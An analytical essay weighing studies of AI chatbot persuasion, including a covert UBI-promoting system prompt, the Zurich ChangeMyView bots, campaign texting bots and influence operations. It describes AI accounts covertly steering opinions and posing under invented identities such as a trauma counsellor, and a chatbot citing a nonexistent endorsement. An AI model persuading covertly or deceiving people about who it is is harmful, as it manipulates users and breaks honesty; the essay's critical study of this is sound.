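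For the first, the researchers used the period before the UBI experiment began. They paid all participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. Some participants' chatbots had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, while the others had an instruction to be balanced. Opinions in the two groups differed by 0.17 SD while the instructions were in force and by 0.10 SD three weeks later. After about nine weeks, the difference was 0.03 SD and could have been due to chance.

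A hidden instruction can therefore change opinions when the subject is certain to come up. But this doesn't show whether the UBI prompt would do so, because that prompt allowed only a sentence or two. The social media prompt let the chatbot keep making its case for as long as the subject lasted, and even steer web searches towards favourable evidence.

In the second check, 1,000 people recruited through Prolific had one conversation, about either UBI or an unrelated topic. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD, so both models can argue effectively about UBI with people who are paying attention. DeepSeek was the default in the main experiment, and only 28% of participants switched to Claude at any point during the eight weeks, so most of the covert arguments probably came from DeepSeek, which had the smaller effect in this check.

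### Why the tenfold gap may be too large

The researchers measured the overt effect within minutes of the conversation, but many people in the covert group had last heard an argument about UBI days or weeks before the final survey. In the 24 hours before the survey, about a quarter of respondents had a conversation that could have led to UBI. Among them, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, almost three times the overall figure. The researchers didn't assign people to have these late conversations, so this is only weak evidence that the effect fades.

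The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the overt effect would have lasted, and in other experiments the effect of overt conversations has often mostly faded. If a third of the 0.36 SD overt effect remained after a month, as Lin and colleagues estimated for their American voters, it would be 0.12 SD, or roughly three to four times the covert effect instead of ten times.

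Some people may also have changed their answers to be obliging. After several minutes with the chatbot, the overt group rated it 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade them than the control group rated a chat about autumn. In the covert group, the difference was only 0.13 SD, so this bias is less likely to have affected the covert result, though that result is not very precise.

### What the users noticed

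Even so, the covert group rated the service as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both effectively and secretly, because arguing more often or more forcefully would drive people away.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. People in the covert group sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the service just as much. The damage was to what they said they would do, and they were being paid to stay. The researchers also tried only one instruction, which was deliberately restrained. A company could train the model to be more persuasive or change which sources it searched, and either change might be less noticeable than a sudden remark about UBI.

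Other features of the study probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers picked an easy issue and added elements to make it come up, and participants had a financial reason to keep chatting. The same instruction would probably be less effective at promoting a presidential candidate.

### The undisclosed bots on ChangeMyView

The University of Zurich's experiment on r/ChangeMyView involved people whom nobody was paying, because none of them knew they were in a study. The neuroscientist David Eagleman describes the design in an essay. Over four months, AI accounts replied to people who had posted an opinion, and the researchers counted a success whenever the poster publicly acknowledged a change of mind. There were three kinds of bot:

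- Generic bots, which saw only the text of the post, succeeded 17% of the time.
- Personalised bots, which also had basic information such as the poster's age, location and politics, succeeded 18% of the time.
- Bots trained on comments that had won people over in the past succeeded 9% of the time.

Eagleman puts the average success rate for human users at about 3%. He takes the increase from 17% to 18% as a sign that even a little personal information makes a bot more persuasive. But at these success rates, the researchers would have needed about 11,000 comments from each kind of bot to distinguish a one-point difference from chance.

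The comparison with human users isn't fair either. A popular post attracts dozens of replies, many of them short or late, and at most a few can change the poster's mind. The human average includes all of these replies, while the bots wrote full replies to posts the researchers had selected. A fair test would have randomly assigned each post a reply from a bot or a person, with similar timing and length. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash, so outsiders can't check how they chose the posts or counted successes.

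Eagleman thinks that nobody was tricked and that the bots won because they "simply made better arguments". This is hard to accept, because the bots' invented identities included a trauma counsellor as well as the rape victim. Linch calls the study unethical but finds the lying informative, because anyone running a real manipulation campaign would lie too. That's a fair point, but because the bots lied, the experiment can't separate the effect of their arguments from the effect of their lies.

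The people on the forum had not consented to being studied and had no chance to withdraw, whereas participants in the UBI experiment agreed to take part and knew they might see persuasive material. That makes the UBI study more ethical but a little less realistic, since some participants may have been on their guard.

The Zurich result suggests that AI-written comments can change some minds in a real forum without anyone noticing the bots. But people post on r/ChangeMyView because they want someone to argue with them, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who don't want that.

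### How many people will talk to a political bot?

Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to chat with an AI about politics. This widely repeated figure comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), but the original is a bit less striking.

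Researchers, most of them at Yale, ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 102 sent the chatbot at least one message, and 73 (0.9%) sent at least two. Most of the others presumably scrolled past. The 0.9% is a response rate to one advertisement from a university, and doesn't show that the other 99% would refuse to discuss politics with a chatbot they were already using.

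Companies that sell AI texting to campaigns report similar rates, however. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026 from a partner at one of them, Vector Political. *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* (KSL) gives figures for a Wisconsin Supreme Court race in which a group supporting the Democratic-aligned candidate hired the company Convos.

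| Approach | Contacts | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advert offering $1 | 8,253 people | 73 with two or more messages | 0.9% |
| Vector Political's texts | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Convos in Wisconsin | Over 1 million voters | Over 10,000 | About 1% |

Vector Political also claims that 5% to 10% of people respond to its texts. If so, most of those who respond must send only one reply, perhaps to ask the campaign to stop, because even 5% of 2.5 million would be 125,000 responses. The companies reported these numbers themselves and have an incentive to make them look good.

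Getting someone's attention costs money too. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video advert. Simon cites this as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become, but the comparison depends heavily on one assumption. The researchers assumed that a chatbot would be as effective in the real world as in their survey experiments, while an advert would keep only 1% of its effect. They had asked 12 experts about the adverts, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median answer was 14%. With that figure, an advert that costs 5 cents to show and has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points in a survey would cost

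$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

per persuaded voter, so adverts would be far cheaper than chatbots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too generous to the chatbots, because the people who came from Meta engaged less than the people they had paid through Prolific.

### Multiplying reach by effect

Reach limits what even a very persuasive chatbot can do to a whole electorate. The average shift is the share of voters who have a conversation multiplied by how far the conversation moves them. If 1% of voters have a conversation that moves them 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and nobody else moves, the average changes by

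0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points

No opinion poll could detect a change that small. Reaching ten times as many voters would have the same effect as making the chatbot ten times as persuasive, but most people couldn't move that far on the scale.

A tenth of a point can still matter, because elections can be very close. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. If a chatbot had talked with 1% of those voters, or about 60,000 people, and gained a candidate one vote per hundred conversations, the candidate would have gained about 600 votes, enough to change the result. That rate is a little less than the immediate effect of each bot in the Harris and Trump experiment. But the campaign would have had to contact nearly every voter in the state, and its opponent could have done the same.

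The same calculation makes covert persuasion look more worrying than its small effect suggests. Suppose half of all voters used a chatbot whose owner had given it the hidden instruction from the UBI experiment. The average opinion would move by

0.5 × 0.034 = 0.017 SD

A campaign that had overt conversations with 1% of voters would move it by only

0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036 SD

The covert method would have almost five times the effect, although each person's opinion would barely change. Only a few companies could do this, and they would have to keep doing it without anyone noticing. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect a hidden instruction by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its replies change, since the persuasion has to appear in them.

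### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used conversational AI before the American midterm elections of November 2026. A person usually wrote the first text message, and the chatbot took over if the voter replied. The company Convos worked with about 10 campaigns in 2025, and by July 2026 it had signed up roughly half of its target of 100 for the year. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes one user, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who was campaigning to restrict data centres and called himself "personally pretty against AI". Some of the chatbots were used to persuade voters, while others mainly recorded what voters cared about.

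No campaign seems to have published a comparison between voters its chatbot texted and similar voters it didn't text. Chris Taylor, the candidate Convos was promoting in Wisconsin, won by a large margin, but this doesn't show that the chatbot helped. Even at the rate Chen and colleagues assumed, five votes gained per hundred conversations, 10,000 conversations would have produced 500 votes.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in the real world as in experiments, somebody would have noticed by now. He reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, and then did badly. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If AI had produced a late swing towards the side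 that used it most, one would expect the polls to have underestimated the Republicans instead.

The reply rate is the most relevant part of this argument. The adverts are a poor test because they are AI-generated videos, and the experiments found AI persuasive mainly in conversation. The polling error is also far too large to show whether chatbots had an effect. If texting moved the vote by a tenth of a point, nobody could detect it within a four-point error that has many other possible causes. The election results are good evidence that AI didn't transform the midterms, but they can't rule out the effects that the reach calculation predicts.

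### Influence operations

Tadepalli also considers foreign influence operations, whose operators have fewer scruples than political campaigns do. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups in countries such as Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In the first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. More recently, the advocacy group the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but nobody has measured whether they did.

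These cases mostly involved posting comments rather than sustained conversations with individuals, so they don't test the kind of persuasion that worked in experiments. The first report also describes models from 2024 or earlier and covers only the operations OpenAI caught, which may have been the clumsier ones. The Zurich bots are the clearest documented case of undisclosed AI accounts arguing with individual people, and they became known because the researchers themselves disclosed them.

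Important uses of technology in politics can stay hidden for some time. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) gives the example of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which publicly dismissed data-driven methods while relying heavily on digital advertising and on voters' social media data from the company Cambridge Analytica. The main uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may also become known only later. That possibility is a good reason not to treat the lack of evidence as final, but it isn't evidence that a hidden campaign worked.

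### When voters start the conversation

Tadepalli and Simon both think the main obstacle is getting people's attention, which is probably true for a campaign that has to interrupt them. Attention is less of an obstacle when the voter asks the question. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

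At a rate of one conversation in ten thousand, a chatbot service with 100 million American conversations a week (an invented number) would still get 10,000 requests for voting advice a week. Convos took almost three weeks to have that many conversations in Wisconsin. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics to be politically engaged and therefore hard to persuade. That's probably true of most of them, but someone who asks a chatbot how to vote may well be undecided.

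A chatbot could influence these people even if nobody had tuned it to persuade. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots described the Republicans' economic message more coherently than the Democrats', possibly because the Republicans had presented theirs more consistently. Chatbots also make mistakes. KSL quotes a political consultant who asked ChatGPT in 2024 whom to vote for as a "MAGA Republican". ChatGPT recommended a candidate because of a Trump endorsement that didn't exist.

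Bots that people summon into public arguments may also influence bystanders. When someone tags Grok under an opponent's post, bystanders may be more likely than the opponent to change their minds, since they may not have a strong opinion yet. Bobek and colleagues recorded what people asked Grok, but not whether anyone who read the answers believed them.
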